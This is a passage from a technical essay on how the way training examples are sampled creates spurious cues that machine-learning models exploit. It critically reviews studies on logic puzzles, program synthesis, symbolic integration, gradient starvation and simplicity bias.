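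The table compares this with the two samplers above. In each row, 1% of natural cases are positive and the dataset is balanced. The paired figures are for cases with and without the feature.

| Sampler and feature | Log-odds in the population | Selection term | Log-odds in the dataset | Accuracy of the feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random negatives, feature predicts nothing | −4.6 / −4.6 | 4.6 / 4.6 | 0 / 0 | 50% |
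| Negatives without the feature favoured nine to one | −4.6 / −4.6 | 6.2 / 4.0 | 1.6 / −0.6 | 70% |
| Random negatives, feature is a true cue | −2.3 / −7.5 | 4.6 / 4.6 | 2.3 / −2.9 | 92.5% |

The sampler with the highest score had nothing wrong with it. Drawing the zeros at random would have caused the same problem in the Schubert data. In network data, the number of links each item has can be enough to predict the label.

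Scoring the rule on a labelled sample of natural cases distinguishes the two faults. The border rule has an AUC of 0.925 in both the dataset and the population, whereas the AUC of the nine-to-one rule falls from 0.7 in the dataset to 0.5 in the population. Despite its high AUC, the border rule may be useless for the question of interest, because only 8.8% of the natural cases with the feature are positive and the rule can't separate them from the negative cases that have it.

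The formula also shows why removing easy negatives is risky. To match the negatives to the positives, so that 95% of both have this feature, the sampler must keep negatives with the feature 171 times as often as negatives without it. That is a much larger distortion than nine to one, and it works only because it cancels a true cue. Going further and keeping only negatives with the feature makes its absence a perfect sign of a positive, as happened with the distant countries. Matching can also change the selection term for other features, which limits what balancing can do.

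### Generators for NP-hard problems

The sampler in each of these examples could have been better. But for some problems, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast program can produce a fully representative set of labelled examples.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. If the answer is yes, that choice is the proof. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a proof. Nobody knows of a way to give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof, and most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are different. A problem is NP-hard if one can quickly translate every problem in NP into it.

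Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, consider a program that generates instances of an NP-hard problem with correct labels. They assume that NP and coNP differ and that the program's running time grows no faster than some power of the instance's size. They prove that the program can't produce every instance, and that telling apart the positives and negatives it does produce is not NP-hard.

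The proof uses the program's random choices as evidence of the label. An efficient program can make only a limited number of coin flips, and anyone who has the list of flips can rerun the program to get the same instance and label. So every instance the program can produce has a short proof of its label, whether the label is yes or no. The generated task therefore belongs to both NP and coNP. If the two classes differ, no NP-hard problem can belong to both. For satisfiability, a program can produce any satisfiable formula by choosing a solution and then adding clauses that agree with it. The formulas it cannot produce must therefore be unsatisfiable, and their selection rate is zero.

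The generated data may still contain no usable cue. Suppose a program multiplies two large random primes and labels the product by whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The program is efficient and the labels are correct, but nobody knows a fast way to get the label from the product. The task is in both NP and coNP, yet it still seems to be very hard. Yehuda and colleagues agree that the generated problems are not necessarily trivial, although they suspect that many are easier than they look.

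They also describe an extreme case, an NP-hard problem for which the first bit of almost any efficiently generated instance reveals the label. The construction relies on a set of strings that efficient programs almost never produce. Their printed proof doesn't show that this set is NP-hard, and there is reason to doubt that it is. If it were, an efficient program could generate satisfiable formulas and translate them into members of the set, which seems to contradict the claim that efficient programs almost never produce such strings. The two main results don't depend on this construction.

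Yehuda and colleagues also trained networks on a real problem, query containment. One database query is contained in another if, on every possible database, the second returns all the results of the first. They drew a small set of query pairs and labelled them with a theorem prover; about half were contained. They then made 99 more pairs from each by random changes that preserve the label. After training on 15 million pairs, the networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. The networks did worse on the complete set of 537,477,120 pairs of two-condition queries, where always answering "not contained" is right more than 90% of the time. They did worse still on a balanced set of long queries with ten and eight conditions.

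Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks exploited a property of the generation method, but they don't identify it. Their list of changes suggests that it could be the number of distinct variables in each query. If the first query is contained in the second, making the first one stricter preserves the label, so for these pairs they merged variables in the first query and split variables in the second. For pairs without containment, they did the opposite. Each new pair started from the previous one, so the differences could build up over the 99 rounds, and the variable counts would probably predict the label. They didn't report how well a model would do from these counts alone.

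If this is the cue, it has little to do with NP-hardness, since a generator for an easy problem could have the same fault. The two extra test sets differ from the training data in other ways. The long queries are at the upper end of the training sizes, and Yehuda and colleagues note that networks trained on such problems often do poorly on larger instances. The drop in accuracy shows that the first test set was misleading, but it doesn't show how much of the 94.2% came from the changes.

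The theorem also concerns what happens as instances grow, so it does not prevent a slow solver from labeling every instance at a small fixed size, as it did for the pairs with two conditions. A generator that misses some instances can still be useful. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a fast generator of satisfiability problems with guaranteed labels, designed to resemble the benchmark the model will be tested on, and reports clear gains from training on this data. These gains are consistent with the theorem, because improving on one benchmark does not require a generator that can produce every possible formula.

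### Competency problems

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to language. It defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, each must have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. The paper's example is the word "amazing" in a film review. A competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negative review, for instance in a sarcastic sentence or after "not", and judges the review as a whole.

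They then model what happens when people collect data for such a problem with a slight bias. A person draws examples from an ideal distribution in which every word is uninformative. If "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the person rejects the review with probability r and draws again. The person therefore keeps all the positive reviews with the word but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. Since the log-odds were zero before selection, the selection formula gives odds of 1/(1 − r) that a review with the word is positive, which is a probability of 1/(2 − r). If the person rejects half of the negative reviews containing "amazing", two thirds of the remaining reviews with the word are positive.

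Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring this back to a half, but it makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test whether each word's label frequencies differ from an even split by more than chance would explain. To keep the risk of any false alarm across 28,000 words at 1%, the test flags a word only if its label frequencies are at least about five standard errors from an even split. In a two-label dataset, a word with r = 0.1 would reach this threshold after about 9,000 appearances. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test flagged a very large number of words, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "there".

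Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are more likely to have artefacts. This is true by their definition, which counts any statistically detectable deviation, but a larger dataset does not make a cue stronger. A word that appears a million times, 50.5% of them with the positive label, would easily count as an artefact but would be almost useless as a shortcut.

Their analysis of edited examples is relevant to samplers that make negatives by altering positives. Suppose editors change texts and relabel them, and the edits and label changes are independent of the individual words. An existing cue then disappears from the edited texts if the label flips half the time. If every edit flips the label, a word that the editors leave in place becomes a cue for the opposite label. For example, if two thirds of the original texts containing the word were positive, two thirds of the edited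 texts containing it are negative. They found few words significantly associated with the label in edited yes-or-no questions, where the label flipped 43% of the time for a typical word. In edited film reviews, where every edit flipped the label, the cues were about as strong as before.

This calculation applies only to the edited texts. If the designer keeps each original along with its flipped copy, any word the editors left alone appears equally often with both labels. Whatever the edit changed can still predict the label, and in the Schubert data that was enough for a perfect rule. Gardner and colleagues call their independence assumptions unrealistic for edits made by people and treat the result as a guideline.

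The main objection to competency problems is that single words often carry information in the natural population. Most film reviews containing "amazing" are probably positive, and a model meant to sort real reviews should use that. Gardner and colleagues want the whole sum in the selection formula to be the same for every word, so they count true cues as artefacts along with those created by sampling. They accept that using such cues is sensible for classifying reviews, but argue that it interferes with testing understanding. Even for testing understanding, they allow exceptions. In a dataset on whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun, "of" after "have" almost always belongs with the noun, and they don't regard this as an artefact.

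A dataset can also pass the test and still have a perfect shortcut. If the label depends on whether a random string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, no single bit predicts it, but a short program can compute it from the whole string. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

The theorem on generators and the calculation with rejected reviews describe the data, not a trained model. A given network may fail to find a cue or may use something better. Gardner and colleagues tested two networks directly. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly tied to it and the 50 least tied to it, and gave the network each word alone. On SNLI, the average probability the network gave the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words than for the others. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of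 the data, the difference was 2.2 points. The networks had learned the associations, but a single word is very unlike a real sentence pair, so the experiment doesn't show how often the associations determine an answer.

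## Experiments that change the sampler and keep the task

A cross-sampler test gives better evidence of what a model relies on than the model's responses to single words do. In logic or arithmetic, a fixed rule determines the correct answer from the input, regardless of how the examples were chosen. A model that has learned the rule should therefore do equally well on examples from any sampler. If a model's score falls when only the sampler changes, it has learned some other rule.

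A good score on both samplers proves less, because the model may be using a cue both share. A fall in score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned something close to the right rule and still make mistakes on kinds of input it rarely saw in training.

### Two samplers for one kind of puzzle

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the test on a family of puzzles they call SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has facts, such as "Alice is lonely", and rules, such as "if lonely and hypocritical, then perfect". The model has to predict whether another statement, such as "Alice is perfect", follows from them. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the puzzle.

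A computer can solve these puzzles by forward chaining. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known to be true, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The depth of a provable statement is the number of rounds needed to reach it. For an unprovable statement, depth is how far an attempted proof gets before it fails.

A puzzle has between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and a depth of 0 to 6. Puzzles drawn uniformly from all possible puzzles would be almost all the same size, because over 99.99% of possible puzzles have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that produce puzzles of all sizes.

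Suppose a puzzle has six adjectives, A to F. The facts are B and C, and there are three rules: A and B give D, B gives E, and B and C give F. The rule-first sampler draws the facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. Here, E and F follow, but D doesn't, because nothing proves A. The sampler then picks one of the six adjectives at random as the question.

The label-first sampler chooses the answers first, using coin flips to make B, C, E and F true and A and D false. Then it makes B and C facts and draws rules, including one that proves E and one that proves F. It rejects any rule that would prove something false, such as "B gives D". Both samplers can produce this puzzle, but with different probabilities.

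Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each sampler, 80,000 at each of the seven depths. They trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

They also proved that BERT is large enough for the task, by choosing weights that carry out forward chaining. The first layer turns the text into a list of rules. Each later layer does one round of chaining. Its attention copies the truth value of each conclusion to every place where the same adjective is a condition, and a small feed-forward network then marks a rule's conclusion as true if all the rule's conditions are true. With n layers, the network can solve any puzzle that takes up to n − 2 steps. The version they programmed scored 100% on puzzles up to depth 10. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them.

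### The scores

The table gives the trained networks' accuracy, in percent, at each depth. The altered sampler in the last row is the label-first sampler with a small change that gives puzzles more alternative proofs.

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
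| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Every network did well on puzzles from its own sampler and much worse on puzzles from a sampler it had not seen. Training on both samplers didn't help with a third that was only slightly different. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason.

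That seems right for the network trained on label-first puzzles. Its accuracy on rule-first puzzles dropped to 53.0% at depth 2, then rose to 69.2% at depth 6. If the network simply found longer proofs harder, its accuracy should have kept falling.

It is less clear what the network trained on rule-first puzzles learned. Up to depth 2 it scored at least 99.3% on both kinds of puzzle, which would be hard to do with crude statistics. It may have learned something like the first rounds of forward chaining and guessed from statistics on longer proofs, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell whether it did.

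Zhang and colleagues state that both samplers can produce every puzzle, so that no kind of puzzle was missing from the training data. This is true of the rule-first sampler, but their printed pseudocode for the label-first sampler seems to leave some puzzles out. It arranges the adjectives in layers, takes the facts from the bottom layer, and gives every true adjective higher up a rule whose conditions all come from the layer just below. It therefore can't produce a puzzle with the fact B and the rules "B gives E" and "B and E give F", because the only rule for F combines a condition from the bottom layer with one from higher up. A network trained on label-first data would never have needed such a rule to find the answer, which may partly explain its lower accuracy on rule-first puzzles. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because accuracy was already down to 66.9% at depth 1, where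 a provable statement follows from the facts by a single rule.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable, but it cannot make a provable one unprovable. Puzzles with many rules therefore tend to have the answer "yes". In the rule-first data, the statement was provable in 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. More facts also make "yes" more likely. A higher average number of conditions per rule makes it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

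The number of rules is largely a true but uninteresting cue, because Zhang and colleagues found the same trend among uniformly drawn puzzles, though its strength depends on the sampler. They also found a trend in the label-first data, even though that sampler decides the answers by coin flips that ignore the number of rules. This trend may come from the final step, in which they kept equal numbers of puzzles at each depth. Depth depends on both the rules and the answer, so selecting by depth can create a link between them.

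To test whether BERT used this cue, they made a balanced version of the rule-first data. For every number of rules up to 80, half of the puzzles had a provable statement, and the distribution of rule counts stayed the same. They generated 5.6 million puzzles and discarded nine out of ten, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor.

At depth 6, the network trained on the original rule-first data scored 95.5% on ordinary rule-first puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But the network trained on balanced data also did worse on balanced puzzles (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%), so the balanced puzzles are probably a little harder in themselves. If so, reliance on the number of rules explains between four and five points of the 7.2-point drop.

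Balancing also improved transfer. At depth 6, accuracy on label-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is still about 31 points below the accuracy of the network trained on label-first data, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure.

### Whether one can remove all such statistics

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all these statistics together is infeasible. If a share p of the puzzles with some property have the answer "yes", balancing the answers by discarding puzzles leaves only a fraction 2(1 − p) of them, so the designer has to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many for the same final number. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes", and the factor is about 5.5. If the average number of conditions is also between 2.65 and 2.75, the share is 97.5% and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the factor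 is 55.6. They describe this growth as roughly exponential and add that there may be countless other statistics, some too complicated for anybody to think of.

Other methods discard fewer examples. All three statistics depend only on the facts and rules, not on the question. A designer could therefore ask two questions about every puzzle, one with a provable statement and one with an unprovable statement, such as E and D in the six-adjective puzzle. Each set of facts and rules would then appear once with each answer, so no statistic of the facts and rules alone, however complicated, could predict the label. The designer would have to discard only the puzzles in which everything is provable, although keeping the depths equal might take some extra sampling. Paired satisfiability instances use a similar idea.

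Pairing does not remove cues that involve the question. For example, no rule in the six-adjective puzzle has A as its conclusion, and A isn't a fact, so a model can tell without any chaining that A is unprovable. The claim that nobody can list every possible cue therefore still holds, but the argument based on the amount of computation required does not.

Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) used much the same idea in *ROBUSTLR*. Their puzzles allow the word "not", so every provable statement has an opposite that is provably false. In one experiment, they trained RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, on puzzles that each had equal numbers of true and false statements. They then tested it on puzzles with small logical edits, such as an added condition, and on puzzles with rules rewritten in an equivalent form. Its average F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) were 0.83 and 0.86,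 about 15% below its performance on puzzles like those in training.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that statistical cues are not the only reason such models fail, since they take the training data to contain none. This conclusion may be correct, but the experiment does not establish it, because equal numbers rule out only cues in the facts and rules alone. If some rule ends in "Erin is kind", the statement "Erin is kind" is probably true more often than "Erin is not kind", and a model could use this without checking the rule's conditions.

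### Newer language models

BERT is small by today's standards. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (M. Roy et al., 2025) tested newer models on SimpleLogic-style puzzles with depths from 0 to 11. One test set used ordinary adjectives, and the other replaced them with random character strings. GPT-5 scored 100% on both without any training on the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives and 65% with random strings.

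Roy and colleagues also trained several small models on 40,000 puzzles of depths 0 to 7. BERT-base scored 71% with adjectives and 61% with random strings, and Qwen3-1.7B, a model from 2025, scored 73% and 53%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because the training set was much smaller and the tests included deeper puzzles.

GPT-5's perfect scores show that strong models can solve such puzzles. GPT-5 was not trained on the sampler's output, so it had little opportunity to learn the sampler's statistics. But Roy and colleagues changed the puzzles' depth and vocabulary and kept the same sampler. Nobody seems to have published a true repeat of the two-sampler test with current models. The test would be most informative for models trained on the generated puzzles, because they are the ones that can learn a sampler's cues.

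*SATQuest* (2025) varies both problem size and task. Language models trained by reinforcement learning on small satisfiability problems also improved on larger problems of the same kind and format. However, training on a simpler task did not improve performance on MaxSAT, a harder task where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

### Programs for a robot in a grid

Karel is a teaching language for controlling a robot that moves around a grid, avoids walls, and picks up or puts down markers. In a standard benchmark, a model sees five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after a program runs, and has to write a program that fits all five. An answer counts as correct if it also works on a sixth pair that the model hasn't seen.

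In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) trained an existing network on the benchmark's data and got 73.52% on its test set. They then kept the test programs but replaced the grids with ones that varied evenly in size, number of walls and markers, and number of markers per cell. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. On grids where 85% of the cells had markers, mostly in large piles, it fell to 0.04%.

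The original grids presumably had few large piles, so the network didn't learn to deal with them. Nothing in the experiment suggests a shortcut. The programs were the same, and the new grids were not too hard for this type of network. When Shin and colleagues trained it on the old programs with evenly varied grids, it scored between 57% and 80% on a range of narrower test sets, including 69% on the grids with large piles.

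Shin and colleagues also changed the programs. Programs without loops or conditions should be the easiest to find, and the network solved 99.24% of those in the original test set. The researchers then generated new programs of this kind, using grids from the training data. Accuracy was 73% for programs with eight actions, 30% for two, and 16% for one. They found that every program in the original data had at least two actions and at least one move, so one-action programs were missing.

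Missing coverage is the obvious explanation, but filling the gap helped only a little. After Shin and colleagues added 20,000 programs of each length from 1 to 20, accuracy on one-action programs was 20%. (There are only five such programs, and the test had ten sets of grids for each, so the change from 16% to 20% is two more correct answers out of 50.)

The benefit of more varied grids also depended on the test. On 36 problems written for students, the original network solved 4 and the network trained on varied grids solved 7. These problems often came with fewer than five pairs of grids. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of pairs shown during training, the two networks solved 12 and 11, respectively, a larger gain than from varying the grids.

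Their own remedy is to choose features that matter, such as the number of markers, and discard examples until each feature is evenly distributed. This requires someone to think of the features first. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) instead searches for training examples that are difficult for the model, and reports that this removes the drops in accuracy on Karel about as well.

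Shin and colleagues also trained networks to compute the last digit of arithmetic expressions, using two common generators for training and a mixture of four for testing. The networks scored 83.83% and 78.25%, and evening out one feature, such as length or the number of brackets, raised these scores by 1 to 7 points. The sampler matters much less here than in Karel, possibly because the task is simpler.

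### Integrals made forwards and backwards

An integral of a function f is a function whose derivative is f. Differentiating is easy for a computer, but integrating is hard, and many functions have no integral that can be written with the usual symbols. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer to write the integral of a given function, as if translating from one language to another.

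"Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics" generates millions of solved integration problems in three ways. The forward generator draws a random function, uses a computer algebra system to integrate it, and keeps the problem if the system succeeds. The backward generator draws a random function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function its answer. The third generator uses integration by parts, which derives new integrals from known ones.

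Lample and Charton point out that these generators produce different problems. On average, forward problems have 19 symbols and their answers have 50. Backward problems have 70 symbols and their answers have 21, because differentiating usually makes an expression longer.

*The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019) reports results for models trained and tested on problems from different generators. A model trained only on backward problems solved 18.9% of forward problems on its first attempt and 27.5% when allowed 50 answers. A model trained only on forward problems solved 10.9% of backward problems on its first attempt and 17.2% when allowed 50 answers. In Lample and Charton's main comparison, their system solved 98.4% of backward problems on its first attempt, while Mathematica solved 84%.

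Davis objects that this comparison used only backward problems. The comparison therefore shows that the transformer is very good at finding a short integral for a very long expression, which is rarely needed. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) adds that the results do not distinguish timeouts from wrong answers, although only the transformer should give wrong answers.

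Davis also suggests a cue that the sampler might create. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a differentiation program will normally write them in a fixed order. If that order is the same throughout the training and test data, a model can learn to reverse the way one program writes derivatives. The other five orders are equally correct, but the model might do much worse on them. Davis offers this as a hypothesis to test.

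The low scores across generators don't show that this happened, because the lengths of the expressions changed as well. No forward problem in the training data had more than 69 symbols, while the average backward problem had 70. No backward answer had more than 75 symbols, while forward answers had up to 508. So in both directions, the model often had to read or write expressions longer than any it had trained on.

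Near-duplicates could also widen the difference. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) and *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) both warn that these generators produce many similar expressions, which can end up in both the training and test sets after a random split. Most of this overlap disappears when the generator changes.

Small edits to individual problems avoid some of these difficulties because they barely change the length. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) reports that the transformer's nearly perfect accuracy broke down under such edits, and when it had to combine problems it could solve separately. These failures are better evidence that the model had not learned a general method than the scores across generators are. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) describes a model that chooses one integration step at a time instead of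 writing the whole answer, and reports that it is more robust to small edits. More recent work, such as *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025), combines several generators to get more varied data.

### Telling a wrong rule from missing coverage

One control is to train the same network on data from the new sampler. If it then does well on the new cases, they are not too hard for it. The SimpleLogic and Karel networks both passed. This check can't distinguish a learned shortcut from missing coverage, though, because the new training data both removes the old cues and fills the old gaps.

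Balancing one cue at a time is more specific but has a similar weakness. The number of rules predicts the answer in rule-first data because puzzles with many rules and an unprovable statement are rare. Balancing the data weakens the cue by adding more of these puzzles, which also gives the network more training on them. The same imbalance can therefore be both a cue and a gap in coverage.

The direction of the errors, which overall accuracy does not show, would help separate the two explanations. If a network relies on the number of rules, it should wrongly answer "yes" when there are many rules and "no" when there are few. If it only does worse on unfamiliar puzzles, its errors should be less one-sided.

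Another control is to compare scores only on cases that both samplers produce fairly often. For integration, one could select forward and backward problems of similar length whose answers are also of similar length, remove near-duplicates of the training data, and test both models on the rest. If most of the gap disappeared, length and overlap with the training data would probably explain it. If the gap remained, one could shuffle the factors in the backward problems to see whether the models had learned the order in which the differentiation program writes them.

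## Why trained models use the leaked signal

The reason a model uses a leaked cue is sometimes obvious. In the KDD Cup, patient ID numbers carried information about cancer that the image features lacked, so the most accurate rule for that data used them. It is harder to explain why networks rely on a cue when another feature of the input predicts the label perfectly, as is usual in puzzles, algebra and pictures of objects.

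### A perfect feature that is slow to learn

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with a label of +1 or −1 and two features. The core feature, which the task is about, is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The other feature, the cue, is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90 of the examples. A logistic regression computes the score a × cue + b × core and uses its sign as the predicted label. Gradient descent starts with the weights a and b at zero and repeatedly moves each a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

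Each example influences a step in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label, which starts at 0.5 for every example. Before scaling by the step size, the update to b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the update to a is 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 0.4 and b becomes 0.05. The cue now moves each score by 4 and the core feature by only 0.05, so the model's predictions match the cue and are wrong on all ten exceptions.

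After a few more steps, a settles near 0.22, where the model assigns a probability of about 0.9 to the label that matches the cue. The model doesn't get every example right until the core feature outweighs the cue, which takes roughly 100 steps. If the cue had been +1 or −1 like the core feature, one step would have been enough.

### How one feature slows the learning of another

Learning the cue is part of why the model learns the core feature so slowly. Once a has settled, the model gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.1 on the 90 examples that match the cue, so they hardly influence b. That probability is 0.9 on the exceptions, but there are only ten of them. The pull on b therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

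Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of it for very wide networks, whose output during training is almost a linear function of their weights. If the learning of two features interacts, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved groups of points. When they shifted the groups so that a straight line could just separate them, the network no longer used the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation did not change this.

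Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores instead of large weights. They tested it on telling blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by three points.

Pezeshki and colleagues' test on coloured digits is weaker evidence of starvation. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on test images where the link between colour and label was reversed, and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. But colour matched the training labels 80% to 90% of the time, while the digit's shape matched 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. A model that preferred colour was using the better predictor in its training data. They also point out that every method they compared was tuned with access to the test conditions.

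### Simple features and complex ones

More training solves the problem in the worked example, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases where it apparently doesn't. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data using only that feature. A linear feature, where all the positives are on one side, needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, positives and negatives alternate in bands, so a feature with seven bands needs six pieces.

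Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one, and with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

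Shah and colleagues then changed the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band feature still predicted all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 94% to 95% on new data, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples, which shows that the easier but less accurate feature had kept them from learning the complex ones. An extensive search over training settings did not fix the problem.

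These networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, well above the 95% achievable with the simple feature alone. They had presumably memorised many of the exceptions, which leaves a network little error from which to learn the perfect features.

Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has this bias on a simplified version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous general definition of the bias for such networks. The claim that the cues in real datasets are usually the simple features is still a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues say.

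### Memorised exceptions and large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that memorisation can keep a model relying on the cue even when the perfect feature is linear. Their data resembles the worked example, with a perfect feature of ±1 and a cue of ±10 that matches the label 90% of the time, but each example also has 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a training loss close to zero, but scored below 40% on test data where the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

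The model classified most examples with the cue and used the random numbers to memorise the hundred or so exceptions. By a rough calculation, once the model has learned the cue, each training step raises an exception's score about 1.5 times as much through the exception's random numbers as through the perfect feature. The model correctly classified only about 30% of new exceptions, whose random numbers it had never seen.

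Puli and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the standard error measure for classification, which logistic regression also uses. If a linear model can separate the training examples, cross-entropy training gradually leads it to the max-margin solution. An example's margin is its score in the direction of the correct label, and the max-margin solution is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A large cue needs only a small weight, and with enough random numbers, the model can also memorise the exceptions using small weights. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution then relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples, although many researchers had blamed shortcuts on having too many weights.

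One proposed remedy is to train with error measures that push all the margins towards the same value. In the proposal's linear example, only the perfect feature can give every example the same margin, because the cue raises the margin for most examples and lowers it for the exceptions. This guarantee requires exceptions. If a sampler creates a cue that matches every training label, as in the original Schubert data, a model that uses only the cue can also have equal margins.

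In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give one reason why classifiers use a cue they don't need, and it applies even without random numbers to memorise. In the two-feature example, the max-margin solution ignores the cue, but training approaches that solution extremely slowly. The cue's contribution to the score settles near 1.1, while the core feature's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it would take about a million steps to become ten times as large as the cue's. Convergence is slower the more often the cue matches the label. The remaining reliance on the cue does no harm in this example, but it would if the cue were much larger when the model is used than it was in training.

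To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that didn't. They then repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every mismatched one. This changed only the sampling frequencies. It added no new images and did not change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

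Their other reason concerns the max-margin solution. On two standard image collections, they found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. They suspect this is because a larger set includes more unusual images. Fitting only the few exceptions with legitimate features therefore takes smaller weights than fitting every example with them, so the max-margin solution uses the cue for the majority and the legitimate features mainly for the exceptions. The fewer exceptions the sampler lets in, the greater this advantage in weight size.

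### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that much earlier work had mixed together. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature, for example because it has large values or covers many pixels. The researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a cue that was right less often, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier. That classifier could also make some use of the cue because the two features were correlated, so they counted as bias only a network's reliance on the cue beyond the classifier's.

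When the cue was easy enough to extract, networks preferred it to the more predictive core feature. With a cue that was 85% predictive and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, this bias grew with the number of layers. ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same preference on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It favoured whichever shape was larger, even when the smaller one was the better predictor.

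Hermann and colleagues, however, found little bias in linear models, and they argue theoretically that linear networks have none. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied heavily on the cue, but the data probably explains the difference. In the basic setup of Hermann and colleagues, each input combines only the two features, so a linear model has no random numbers to memorise exceptions with.

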